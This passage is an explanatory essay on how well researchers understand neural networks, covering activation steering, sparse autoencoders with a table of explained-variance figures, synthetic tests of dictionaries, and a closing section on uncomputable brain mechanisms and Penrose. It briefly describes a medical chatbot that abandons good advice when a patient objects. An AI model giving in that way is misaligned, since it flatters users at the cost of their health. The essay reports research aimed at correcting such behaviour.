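Engineers know all the laws a neural network follows, since each step is simple arithmetic. They can also find out what it will do by running a copy. Altering it is harder, but often possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers could make a medical chatbot less willing to abandon good advice when a patient objects. They write pairs of texts, one where the speaker stands firm and one where the speaker gives in, and record the network's activity on each. They then add the average difference between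 the two sets of recordings to the network's activity while it runs.

This takes little knowledge of how the network produces its outputs. It also tends to work less well on inputs unlike the original pairs, and there is no warning when it fails.

Researchers have made less progress in explaining artificial neural networks than in building them. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each represent one thing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of such patterns, called a dictionary. It approximates the first network's activity at each moment by adding up a few of these patterns, and any activity the sum doesn't reproduce remains unexplained.

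*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for the unexplained part. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) adds figures for a chess program, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds them for an open language model.

| Network | What researchers measured | Explained | Unexplained |
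|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | variation in activity at a middle layer | at least 65% | up to 35% |
| An 18-layer language model (2025) | influence along paths from input to output | 61% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | prompts for which the researchers found their explanation satisfying | about 25% | about 75% |
| Chess program (2026) | variation in the output of each module | over 60% | up to 40% |
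| Qwen-2.5-7B (2026) | variation in activity, leaving out one dominant pattern | 67% | 33% |

Shi and colleagues warn that such figures measure different things and shouldn't be treated as estimates of one quantity. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku also comes from researchers judging their own work.

The Qwen result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The dictionary explains 99.96% of the variation when researchers include the dominant pattern, but that pattern alone accounts for all but about 0.1% of the variation. Similarly, if a recording consists of a loud hum and a quiet voice, an engineer could reproduce almost all of the sound energy while losing a third of the voice.

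A small part of the activity can also have the largest effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the activity representing a concept into two components. The smaller one typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. When the researchers replaced it with the matching component of another concept, the new concept appeared among the network's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger component had this effect in only 5%. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication, but the result is a good reason not to assume that accounting for 65% of the variation provides 65% of an explanation.

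Researchers have also tested their tools on problems with known answers, as Jonas and Kording recommended. In one test, they generated artificial data from 3,200 known patterns. Two kinds of dictionary explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only 3 of the patterns. Another kind recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The researchers could not tell from the share of variation explained whether a dictionary had found the right patterns.

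Researchers can misunderstand even small networks that they study closely. In 2023 researchers explained how some small networks had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as two ways of reordering a set of objects. The next year another team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. Barez and colleagues take this as a warning that several explanations can fit all the evidence, but it is also an example of progress.

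Some researchers think current methods explain only a fraction of what neural networks do. The most detailed methods also take a lot of computing. One kind needs thousands of hours on specialised chips for a network with 9 billion weights, and the largest networks are far bigger. So being able to copy a mechanism perfectly has not quickly led to understanding it. But researchers have been studying modern networks for only a few years, and their partial explanations are already good enough to guide some successful changes to the networks.

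Progress that is possible in principle may still be much slower, but some mechanisms may have little to explain. Suppose a device stores a million random digits and returns the *n*th one on request. People can copy it and learn everything about how it looks up a digit, but no shorter account will tell them why digit 4,071 is a 7. Brains surely have more structure than this, because people handle situations they have never met. They may still contain a great deal of detail that evolution and experience added piece by piece. No one person could hold all that detail in mind, but a group might understand it together, as engineers understand an airliner well even though none of them knows every part.

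### A law that no program can follow

If a brain contained a part that did something uncomputable, people might still be able to understand that part. Suppose it works as an oracle for the halting problem, so it outputs "yes" if a given program eventually stops and "no" if it doesn't. Anyone who has read that one-sentence rule knows what the part does, even though no program can predict all of its outputs.

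A codebreaker can predict a Tunny machine once she knows how its wheels work. But even someone who knew everything about the oracle would have no program that predicted it. She could still predict its outputs by giving a physical copy the same inputs first.

Copies would help with repairs too. If two oracles disagreed, an engineer would know that at least one was faulty, even if nobody knew the right answer. She could test each one on programs for which mathematicians already knew the answer, and replace any that failed.

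People could also explain how an uncomputable device works, in the ordinary sense of saying what its parts do. For example, the accelerating Turing machine can answer every halting question because its steps get shorter fast enough for it to finish infinitely many of them in a finite time. Mathematicians also understand why no program can compute all the busy beaver's records, and have proved that the records eventually outgrow any function a program can compute.

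If Penrose is right that an uncomputable law governs the collapse of quantum states, and the law is fundamental, there may be no smaller mechanism that explains why collapse obeys it. Physicists accept other fundamental laws without one. Neuroscientists would still have to explain how neurons used the collapses to recognise a face or follow a proof, and knowing the law might help them no more than knowing how a transistor works helped Jonas and Kording.

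Some uncomputable functions cannot be understood even in this way. Most functions have no finite description in any given language, for the same reason that most have no program. If part of the brain followed such a function because its behaviour depended on endless arbitrary digits, people might know where the part was, what it was for and how to grow another, but nobody could state its law in full. Penrose expects a law of physics rather than arbitrary digits, so if he is right, people could presumably write the law down.
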